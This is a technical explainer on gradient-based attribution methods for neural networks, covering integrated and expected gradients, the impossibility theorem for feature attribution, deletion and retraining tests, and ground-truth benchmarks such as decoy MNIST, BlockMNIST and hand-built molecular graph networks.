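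However, the projection depends on the units. If the second thermometer used a unit half as large, its readings would be twice as high, and the projected gradient of the model x₁ would be (0.2, 0.4). In the original unit, this is (0.2, 0.8), so the thermometers no longer count equally. The projection also hides the third model's dangerous response to a broken thermometer.

Estimating the directions takes a lot of computation. For handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues could use each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 was too sparse for that, so they trained other networks to learn the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. For IG, they used the directions at the input for the whole path, because points along the path may not lie on the data.

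In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues measured how much of a gradient remains after this projection. They generated 1,024-pixel images of digits that varied in exactly 10 ways, so they knew the directions in which the data varied. The projected gradient had on average 0.31 of the original length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector, so most of the gradient was perpendicular to those directions. They also proved that a classifier that makes no errors can still have gradients perpendicular to the data for almost half of its inputs.

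One proposal is that a good explanation must point in directions in which the data vary. Its proponents concede that this isn't enough, because a random vector in those directions would meet the requirement without depending on the model.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that gradients lie along the data to the extent that the model ignores small amounts of noise in other directions. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, raised the fraction in the digit experiment from 0.31 to 0.68.

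Srinivas and colleagues also state that the best possible classifier has nonzero gradients only for the parts of an image that carry information about the class. This claim needs a further condition, because in the Gaussian version of the suppressor example the best possible classifier gives weight to the suppressor. The claim would hold if the uninformative parts were also independent of the informative ones.

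Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8% on ten ImageNet classes and from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10. It also concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, but made them less stable relative to changes in the output. Blurring the network's internal activations during training recovered more than half of the lost stability for gradients on the pictures of clothes, but almost none on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet classes, the blurring lowered accuracy further, to 66.6%.

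## Can an attribution predict what happens when an input is changed?

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed. If a bank's model rejects a loan application and income has a negative score, the applicant may conclude that a higher income would help. Researchers use the term "recourse" for advice on how to get a better decision. Other people use attributions to look for spurious features, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and assume that a feature with a score near zero could change without affecting the output.

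Neither conclusion follows from an attribution alone. These three one-input models have the same integrated gradients (IG) score at x = 2:

| Model | IG, baseline 0 | Average gradient, data uniform on 0 to 2 | Change in output when x rises from 2 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

With a single input, IG is f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models. Someone who knows only this score can't tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

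### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that every complete and linear method, including IG and Shapley values, has this problem. It treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores for one input and must decide whether the model behaves in a certain way near that input, for example whether its output rises when income rises by up to $5,000.

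As in medical testing, sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that any test based on the scores satisfies

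specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so in the worst case, no way of reading the scores beats random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the question concerns a limited range around the input and that at least some of the baselines lie outside this range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave alike within the range and very differently outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Linear models don't, because their slopes are the same everywhere. For a linear model, dividing an IG score by the difference between the input and its baseline gives the slope, which predicts the effect of any change.

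The proof can use models that are sums of one-input functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. Completeness fixes the score of each one-input function, and linearity lets one score the terms separately. The score of input i is therefore

fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the baselines

Raising or lowering fᵢ away from xᵢ can give the score any value, even if fᵢ stays the same near xᵢ. For the running function at x = 2, with baselines uniform on 0 to 2, expected gradients (EG) give 0.25. Adding a triangular bump of height 5 between 0 and 1 raises the average output by 1.25, so the score falls to −1. A dip of the same size would raise the score to 1.5. Both changes leave the model flat around x = 2.

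Doing this for every term produces two models with identical scores, only one of which has the behaviour in question. A test that uses only the scores must return "yes" with the same probability, p, for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which proves the inequality.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. This is a misreading, because IG satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores, and IG is still a correct division of a difference in output. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, do prove a conflict between requirements. They show that when features are collinear, like the two thermometers that always agree, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. (Completeness there is a property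 of rankings and has nothing to do with sums.)

### How far the gradient can be trusted

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But by the definition of a derivative, its sign predicts whether the output rises or falls when the input is raised by a small enough amount. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

A limit on how fast the slope can change would help. Suppose the slope at x is s, which is positive, and it changes by at most β per unit of x. Raising x by t then raises the output by at least

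s·t − β·t²/2

This is positive for every step shorter than 2s/β. With a slope s of 0.5, the sign is reliable for steps shorter than 10 when β is 0.1, but only for steps shorter than 0.01 when β is 100.

For larger changes, the gradient's sign can often be wrong, even when the model is a simple polynomial. Suppose that raising an input by t changes the output by a·t + b·t², so the slope at the start is a. A step of 1 then changes the output by a + b. If a and b are independent and uniform on −1 to 1, they have opposite signs half the time, and b is larger in size in half of those cases. The output therefore moves against the gradient in a quarter of all cases. This error rate is 2.5% for a step of 0.1 and 45% for a step of 5.

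In a ReLU network, the gradient predicts the output exactly until the changed input crosses into another linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds these crossings along a line, so it could measure how far the prediction stays exact in a chosen direction.

### The average gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues classify the average gradient as incomplete too, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the average gradient also doesn't determine how a model behaves near a single input. All three models in the table above have an average gradient of 0.5, because the average slope over uniform data on 0 to 2 is always (f(2) − f(0))/2.

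The same argument works for other distributions, as long as some of the data lie outside the range of interest. If two models behave in opposite ways near x, we can add to one of them a function that is zero near x but has nonzero slopes elsewhere, scaled so that the two average gradients match. Anyone who sees only the average gradients must then give the same answer for both models, so the inequality also holds for the average gradient.

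The average gradient describes how a model's output changes, on average over a population, when the inputs shift very slightly. It doesn't describe the model's response to any one input, so failing to predict that response isn't a fault in the method.

### Experiments on trained networks

The proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (preprint, 2022) uses models built to make the test fail. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may give real networks a structure that makes attributions more useful, so they also report experiments on trained networks.

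The experiments used two tasks. In the recourse task, the scores had to predict whether changing a feature in a given direction would improve the output. In the spurious-feature task, they had to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

On tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example could do best. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

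The tabular result is consistent with Han and colleagues' account, in which each of these methods fits a linear model over its own neighbourhood. A local method's neighbourhood is closer to the range that the two tasks cover, while IG also depends on slopes near a distant baseline.

The image result is more worrying because it suggests that the theorem's worst case can occur in practice. It also affects the plain gradient, whose guarantee holds only for tiny changes. The experiments don't rule out other uses of these maps, such as finding which part of a photograph contributed to a score.

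### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether an extra $5,000 of income would get a loan approved, a bank can add that amount to the income on the application and run the model again, which gives an exact answer for that change.

Complete attributions also give the change in output, but only if someone computes them for both versions of the application. With the same baseline, the two totals differ by exactly that change. Running the model on both versions gives the same number, so the attributions aren't needed to find it.

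One can test a range of changes by sampling them at random. If the output falls for 5% of the possible changes, 59 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. But random queries can easily miss a failure that occurs in one case in a million. A grid of evenly spaced changes gives a firmer guarantee if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, because the output can't move far between neighbouring points.

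Grids require many runs when several features change together. Testing every combination of ten values for five features takes 100,000 runs. Even changing one value at a time in an image with 150,000 pixel values takes 150,000 runs, whereas a single pass of backpropagation gives all the slopes. So it makes sense to use gradients to choose a few promising changes and then test those directly.

Querying the model also doesn't determine which other inputs, such as taxes paid, should change along with income. The bank has to decide whether it wants to know what the model outputs for an altered form or what would happen to a real applicant with a higher income.

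Outside auditors face a harder problem because they may not trust the explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors or groups of users who pool a model's decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. The number can be very large when there are many features, so checking a company's explanations in general is much harder than answering one applicant's question.

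### Are trained models better behaved?

Models like those in the proof may well be rare among trained models, but a user who relies on this to set the theorem aside needs to know in what way trained models are better behaved.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine which assumptions would be enough. They start with all the models a user considers possible that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining models, as a group, are less able to fit random labels than the starting set.

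If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at an input x doesn't help predict its outputs at other inputs. One can change that gradient by altering the model in a tiny area around x, without affecting its outputs at any given set of other points. A limit on the model's steepness doesn't solve this. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it changes, or if the developer guarantees that the explanation is stable within a stated distance of x.

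This sense of "informative" is easy to satisfy, because any limit on how fast the gradient changes is enough, however loose. In the earlier example, a β of 100 made the sign reliable only for steps of up to 0.01. A useful guarantee would have to state the actual limit, or the distance over which the explanation holds.

Günther and colleagues expect SmoothGrad to behave like the plain gradient when the noise is small, but think IG may differ because its path covers a larger region. However, they prove that SHAP scores aren't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though these scores also depend on the model far from the input. They doubt that current methods would be adequate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation, and suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable their models are.

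Dividing an IG score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input x. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the baseline is at a distance D from x, this average differs from the slope at x by at most M·D/2. This bound is useful when the baseline is close or the model is nearly linear. But a uniform mid-grey image with 150,000 pixel values is about 190 units from a black baseline, so M would have to be tiny for the bound to help.

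The bound that Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove for complete methods doesn't cover IG, because it applies only to methods that give nearly equal scores to models with nearly equal outputs. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but it changes the IG scores by 10 and −10 for an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0).

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proposes checking SHAP by training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If this model easily matches the original model's accuracy, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on that dataset. If it can't, users should be wary of them.

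This is a sensible way to find out whether interactions between features matter. But it doesn't make SHAP scores better at predicting changes, because the models in the proof of the theorem are already additive. SHAP correctly gives the difference between each curve's value at the input and its average, but that difference doesn't depend on what the curve does nearby. Someone who has trained an additive model can read the effect of a change directly from its curves, then query the original model to check that it responds the same way.

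The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that we should keep using flawed explanation methods as long as they do more good than harm. That is reasonable for an engineer who uses an attribution map to decide what to test next, since a wrong guess wastes only a little time. A loan applicant who spends a year raising the wrong number on the form loses much more, and the bank could have checked the advice by running its model once with that number changed.

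## What do tests that remove inputs show?

Researchers also run models on changed inputs to test explanation methods. Replacing the pixels that a method ranks as most important should change the output more than replacing other pixels. Most faithfulness scores that papers report for gradient methods come from such tests.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
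2. Replace the highest-ranked inputs with a fill-in value, such as black or an average colour, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next highest as well, record the output again, and continue until nothing of the original is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of inputs replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with an image that contains only the fill-in and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better.

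The investor's model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, is small enough to test by hand. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zero give scores of 105,000 and 10,000, while the gradient is 1.05 and 10. The fill-in here is zero:

| Ranking | Start | After one removal | After two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG: first investment on top | $115,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
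| Gradient: second investment on top | $115,000 | $105,000 | $0 |

Integrated gradients (IG) easily outperforms the gradient on tests that remove inputs. These tests measure the effect of removing an input entirely, which is what an attribution describes. The gradient's poor result doesn't make it unfaithful, because it describes influence, the effect of changing an input slightly, and it was right about that.

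### Eighteen measures on synthetic data

Erion and colleagues used a related set of tests to compare expected gradients (EG) with IG, the plain gradient and random scores. They trained each model on 900 examples of synthetic data with correlated features and tested it on 100.

Each test either keeps the highest-ranked inputs and masks the rest, or removes the highest-ranked inputs by masking them. It ranks inputs by how positive their scores are, by how negative they are, or by absolute size. To mask an input, it substitutes the input's mean, a random value from the data ("resample") or an estimate based on the remaining inputs ("impute"). A higher number is better in all 18 combinations, six of which are in the table.

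| Measure | EG | IG | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep negative, resample | 3.551 | 3.476 | −0.112 | −0.093 |
| Remove positive, impute | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute, mean | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.593 |
| Keep absolute, impute | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, impute | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

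EG came first on 17 of the 18 measures, but its lead over IG was small. The lead was 1.7% on "keep positive, mean" and never more than about 7%.

Erion and colleagues call EG's lead significant, with p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. This calculation assumes that the 18 measures are independent, but they all come from the same kind of synthetic data and the same attribution methods. If the three ways of masking always produced the same winner, there would be only six separate results, and the probability of winning all six by chance would be 1.6%. Even six is too many, because keeping the most positive inputs is almost the same operation as removing the most negative ones. With mean masking, EG scored 3.731 and 3.759 on those two tests. Results on a few new datasets would be much better evidence than 18 measures on similar data.

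EG did far better than the gradient on the positive and negative tests, where the gradient did about as well as random scores. This is probably because the gradient's sign often differs from the sign of the input's effect. In a linear model, an input with a slope of 2 that lies one unit below its mean lowers the output by 2 compared with the mean, although its gradient is positive. If half the values lie below the mean, the gradient's sign is right about half the time.

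The tests that use absolute values avoid this problem, and the gradient did much better on them. On "keep absolute, mean", its result was 78% of the way from random scores to EG. It would have been fairer to compare EG with the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from its mean, which equals EG when the model is linear.

### Ablations on photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a 2020 experiment on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. The experiment used path methods with different baselines to rank the pixels, with 500 gradient samples per map, and then replaced the top pixels with either a mean value or a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from the training data, as in EG, and baselines of uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well when the test blurred the pixels.

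Removing single pixels is a weak test because the neighbours of a missing pixel reveal most of what it contained. The same experiment therefore included a test that removes a whole box around the map's centre of mass. In that test, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The object is often in the middle of a photograph, as is the centre of mass of random noise, so this test barely distinguishes a good map from a useless one.

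### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Painting a fifth of a photograph's pixels grey produces an image unlike any the network saw in training. If the output falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may handle unfamiliar images badly. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that it also applies to IG and EG, because their paths pass through inputs unlike the training data.

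Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test photograph, trains a new network on the altered photographs and measures its accuracy. The new network has been trained on photographs with grey patches, so if its accuracy is low, the removed pixels probably contained information that it needed.

In tests that remove inputs, the gradient and IG did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, with or without ordinary SmoothGrad. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did beat the random ranking. The first averages the squares of the scores over the noisy copies, and the second takes the variance of the scores.

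For gradients, the earlier identity for the mean squared slope also links these variants to SmoothGrad:

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

Positive and negative slopes that cancel in SmoothGrad still count in the other two, which may explain part of their success.

Correlated features can make a correct explanation score badly on ROAR. Suppose a model reads only the first of two thermometers that always agree. A faithful method gives all the importance to that thermometer. ROAR then removes its readings and trains a new model, which learns to use the second thermometer and is just as accurate. The first thermometer therefore seems unimportant, although the explanation was right about the original model.

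ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed inputs add to the remaining data. This helps an engineer decide which sensors to stop buying, but it is much less useful for checking an existing model. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a new network for every fraction of pixels removed. Testing five methods at five fractions takes 25 training runs.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong and colleagues describe another problem, which is that the shape of the removed area can give away the class. Removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the hole harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It doesn't retrain the network,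 which saves up to 99% of the computation.

Bhusal and colleagues applied ROAD to the gradient and to IG with a baseline of zero, using 1,000 test images from each of three datasets. Higher scores are better, and these are for ordinarily trained networks:

| Dataset | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Small clothing images | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 0.13 | 0.33 |

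Integrated gradients clearly performs best here, but the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging the gradients from the effect of multiplying by the distance from the baseline. Including the gradient multiplied by the input, which involves no averaging, would have separated the two.

### Rankings that depend on the fill-in

ROAD changes the fill-in to make the test fairer, but changing the fill-in can also change which method scores best. In work posted in December 2025, Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs. They tried 11 fill-ins across their experiments, including black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the fill-in that someone could choose a fill-in to favour a particular method. The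 same happened with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

For ResNet50, the insertion test gave much more stable rankings, based on 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues found that a flaw in the test explains this stability. They measured how unusual each altered picture was for the network by its distance from the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. Insertion starts with a picture made entirely of fill-in, so methods score well mainly by quickly restoring something the network can recognise.

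Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable ranking. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 fill-ins, and the ranking still depended on the fill-in.

An ideal fill-in would erase the information in a pixel while leaving a natural picture. None of the standard ones did both, and those that erased more information tended to produce stranger pictures. Using a generative model to fill in something plausible can fail badly. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good explanation ranks the snow highest, so the test removes the snow, and the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

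Picard and colleagues propose a fill-in made for the network under test. They start with an image and adjust it until the activations that feed the network's last layer are close to zero, so the image contains as little evidence as possible for any class. This gave a better balance between erasing information and keeping pictures natural. Because each network has its own fill-in, however, scores are harder to compare between networks.

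### Why a matching baseline tends to win

In a linear model with slopes wᵢ, replacing input xᵢ with the fill-in cᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − cᵢ)

This drop is exactly the input's IG score when the baseline is c. A removed input stays removed, so its drop also counts at every later step. With d inputs, the first drop counts d times and the last counts once. The area under the deletion curve is therefore smallest when the largest drops come first. IG with a baseline equal to the fill-in puts them in that order, so no other method can give a smaller area. The same argument works for any model that adds up functions of single inputs.

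Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, IG with a zero baseline and the gradient multiplied by the input are both optimal when removed inputs are replaced with zero. If they are replaced with the mean instead, the optimal scores are those of EG with baselines from the same data. This match may explain some of EG's lead under mean masking in the synthetic tests.

In the investor's model, changing only the fill-in can change which explanation wins. If the fill-in is $95,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the drops are now $5,250 and $10,000. IG with a baseline of zero still ranks the first investment highest, so the capital goes from $115,000 to $109,750 and then to $99,750. With the gradient's ranking, it goes to $105,000 and then to $99,750, so the gradient wins.

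A test can also lower each input by the same amount. If it takes one dollar from each investment, the drops are $1.05 and $10, which equal the slopes, so the gradient's ranking is optimal. Picard and colleagues consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each input, and state that the saliency map and SmoothGrad are then optimal for deletion. They have the direction reversed, because adding a positive number to the input with the largest positive slope raises the output the most. Their result would hold if the test subtracted the noise. They are still right that, even for a linear model, the best method depends on how the test changes the inputs.

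When inputs interact, IG scores may not match the effects of removing inputs, even if the baseline is the same as the fill-in value. For example, with the model max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃, inputs of 1, 0.9 and 1, and zero as both the baseline and the fill-in, IG gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.4, because x₁ is larger than x₂ all along the path.

| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
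| x₁, x₃, x₂ (IG) | 1.3, 0.9, 0 | 2.2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (best) | 1.3, 0.4, 0 | 1.7 |

When x₁ is removed, the output depends on x₂ instead. IG doesn't show this because its path shrinks all the inputs together, whereas the deletion test removes them one at a time and so tests combinations that aren't on the path. Deep networks have many such interactions, so a matching baseline tends to have an advantage there, but not always. It's still sensible to distrust a comparison that uses only one fill-in, especially if that fill-in is also the baseline of the paper's proposed method.

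### Gradient, SmoothGrad and IG in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) includes one of the more careful recent comparisons. It uses 565 test photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and three networks, and it selects each method's settings on 50 other photographs. One test removes pixels in order of their absolute scores and measures the area under the curve for the first fifth of the removals. The other removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels, because neighbouring pixels can reveal a single missing one. Removed pixels are replaced with the photograph's average colour, and lower numbers are better. The table uses the settings that did best on removal tests during selection.

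| Network and test | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pixels | 8.08 | 7.02 | 7.93 |
| ViT-B/16, patches | 6.03 | 5.03 | 5.71 |
| VGG-16, pixels | 10.96 | 9.24 | 11.89 |
| VGG-16, patches | 6.47 | 5.77 | 6.44 |
| ResNet-50, pixels | 5.91 | 5.19 | 5.82 |
| ResNet-50, patches | 5.03 | 4.49 | 4.95 |

SmoothGrad did better than IG and the gradient in every row. IG was usually a little better than the gradient, but clearly worse when the test removed pixels from the photographs given to VGG-16. IG's black baseline doesn't match the fill-in for removed pixels, which may have hurt its results. Versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat all three methods on every network, with pixel scores of 6.12, 7.89 and 4.43.

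SmoothGrad may lead partly because its high scores cluster on the object. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, 68% of its 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were on the object, compared with 50% for IG and 39% for the gradient. When high scores cluster, the pixel test removes neighbouring pixels together, so less of the missing content survives next to the holes. That would help SmoothGrad even if the pixels the network uses were more scattered. Clustering is a weaker explanation for the patch test, where SmoothGrad also led.

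These results look very different from those of Bhusal and colleagues, where IG scored up to two and a half times as high as the gradient. The networks, fill-ins and scoring formulas all differ, so it is unclear which is responsible. For now, the claim that IG is more faithful than the gradient applies to a particular test, not in general. SmoothGrad has better support in the 2026 comparison, but Hooker and colleagues found no such advantage when they retrained the networks.

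### Removal tests and the average gradient

None of these experiments includes the plain average of the gradient over a dataset. They rank the inputs separately for each example, whereas an average gradient gives one ranking for all examples. Leino and colleagues did use class averages in their VGG16 curves, but for units inside the network.

A deletion test could rank the inputs once by average gradient and remove the same inputs from every example, but it would be unfair to the average gradient in the same way as to the plain gradient. In the earlier group of investors, the second investment has the higher average gradient, but replacing the first with its mean changes the capital more. A ranking by average gradient would therefore do badly in the test, even though it correctly identifies the investment where an extra dollar adds more capital on average.

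A test that suits the average gradient would raise one input by the same amount in every example and measure the change in the average output. For very small shifts the prediction is correct by definition, so the interesting part is how quickly it gets worse. For the running function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with data uniform on 0 to 2, the average gradient is 0.5:

| Shift applied to every x | Rise in average output | Rise per unit of x |
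|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For a shift of 0.1, the prediction is 5% too high relative to the average gradient. For a shift of 1, it is twice the true rise. A test like this needs no fill-in, but it requires choosing the size of the shift, and large shifts can also push examples outside the data.

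## What do tests with a known right answer show?

Removal tests score an explanation by how much the model's output changes when inputs are damaged, so the results depend on the kind of damage. Researchers can instead set up a case where they already know which inputs matter and check whether the explanation highlights them.

Researchers usually build these tests by planting a feature in the training data that gives away the label. But the network may not learn to use that feature. If it learns the shapes of digits and ignores a planted mark, a faithful map highlights the digits, and the test wrongly counts this as an error. Researchers therefore have to check separately that the network relies on what they planted.

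### A mark in the corner

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tests expected gradients (EG) on a version of decoy MNIST. MNIST contains small pictures of handwritten digits, and the decoy version adds a patch in the top left corner whose brightness is 255 × y/9, where y is the digit, so it ranges from black for a 0 to white for a 9. A network trained on these pictures was right more than 99% of the time. Removing the patch from the test pictures confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

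EG, with training pictures as baselines, highlighted the patch. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, highlighted the digit, so its map looked much more like the explanation people would expect. The article gives example maps but no count over the test set. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a convincing map can be wrong.

Expected gradients (EG) can assign importance to the black corner in a picture of a 0 because it draws its baselines from the data, and most of them are brighter in that corner. Integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline would miss the corner, as it misses the black parts of a killer whale.

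### A digit that changes places

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a test called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half the pictures and on the bottom in the other half. The networks were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the square pattern hardly ever changed a prediction.

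For networks trained in the ordinary way, saliency maps highlighted the square pattern as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps highlighted the pattern because the digit appears in that position in other pictures. To test this, they trained new networks on pictures with the digit always on top, and the maps for these networks highlighted only the digit.

A smaller version of the task has ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and that value is the class. The other nine inputs are 0. The model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is always right, but its gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs, wherever the signal is. A nonlinear network's gradient could distinguish the input with the signal, but ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units also gave the five inputs equal weight. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network can have the same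 property.

These gradients correctly measure each input's influence, but they mislead someone who wants to know which input determined this prediction. In the ten-input model, IG with a baseline of zero correctly identifies the signal, because every other input equals its baseline.

However, the square pattern in BlockMNIST isn't zero, and IG and SmoothGrad also highlighted it. So did occlusion, which covers small areas of the picture and records how the output changes. This suggests that the pattern affects the class score, though rarely by enough to change the prediction. If so, some of the highlighting is faithful, and the check on predictions was too weak to rule that out.

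Adversarially trained networks gave maps that highlighted only the digit. The explanation method was the same, so the improvement came from the network.

### Networks with weights set by hand

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoid the uncertainty about training by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. They designed each network to detect one motif, a particular group of connected atoms in a molecule.

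These are graph neural networks, in which each atom has its own list of numbers. In every layer, an atom adds up messages from the atoms bonded to it and uses the sum to update its list. The hand-set weights make these updates carry out a series of logical rules, such as "a carbon with exactly one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen". Matuszek and colleagues checked each network on molecules that contain its motif and on more than five million that don't, and found no errors.

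They then tested explanations on up to 10,000 molecules with each motif and up to 10,000 without it. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom. A perfect explanation scores every motif atom in a molecule above all its other atoms and gets an AUROC of 1, while 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Each network has two versions that differ only in the last step, the readout. Its input is a number, a, for each atom, which is positive only if the atom meets all the final conditions. One readout takes the largest a in the molecule. The other combines the values of a into an output that can't exceed 1.

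| Method | Motifs with perfect scores, largest-value readout | Mean AUROC | Motifs with perfect scores, capped readout | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline 0 | 1 of 14 | 0.971 | 11 of 14 | 0.999 |
| Gradient × input | 1 of 14 | 0.971 | 0 of 14 | 0.500 |
| Saliency map | 1 of 14 | 0.972 | 0 of 14 | 0.500 |

The saliency map fails with the capped readout because of saturation. If only one atom has a positive a, the readout is 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which is the running function. A molecule with the motif always has an output of exactly 1, so it lies at the corner or on the flat part. The slope is 0 on the flat part, and software treats it as 0 at the corner, so every atom's score is 0. IG's path crosses the part where the output rises, so it includes nonzero slopes.

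With the largest-value readout, IG and the saliency map do equally well on average. Most of the perfect scores disappear because a molecule can contain several copies of a motif, and the readout sends the gradient to only one copy, while a perfect score requires all copies to score highly. That requirement is reasonable, but it is a convention, since the network would still detect the motif if the molecule lost one copy. The only motif with perfect scores for this readout occurs in just 22 test molecules.

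### Tracing an error in IG

With the capped readout, IG was imperfect for 39 of 7,660 molecules with motif 1, 173 of 1,137 with motif 4, and 2 of 31 with motif 5. Matuszek and colleagues knew the weights, so they could find out why.

Motif 4 includes a nitrogen atom with two ethyl groups, which are short carbon chains. The nitrogen can have three or four carbon neighbours, and the network uses separate units for the two cases. In the traced molecule, the fourth neighbour is a methyl carbon outside the motif, but integrated gradients still scored it higher than two atoms in the motif.

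The unit for four neighbours adds up the messages from the carbons and subtracts 3. Each message is the product of three numbers, one each for the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond. Along IG's path, all three are scaled by α, so each message is α³ and the unit's activation is

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The unit's activation is zero until α reaches about 0.91 and rises to 1 at the end of the path. Once the unit is active, increasing the methyl carbon's input increases the activation, which can affect the output through the later layers. The carbon's gradient starts to rise at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. This brief increase is enough to produce the high score.

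If the methyl carbon is removed completely, the units for three neighbours take over and the output stays at 1. But if it is only partly present, neither set of units works properly and the output can fall to 0. IG's score is a correct share of the rise along its path, but that path includes molecules with a fraction of an atom, such as 97%. The score is therefore misleading for a chemist, because real molecules contain only whole atoms.

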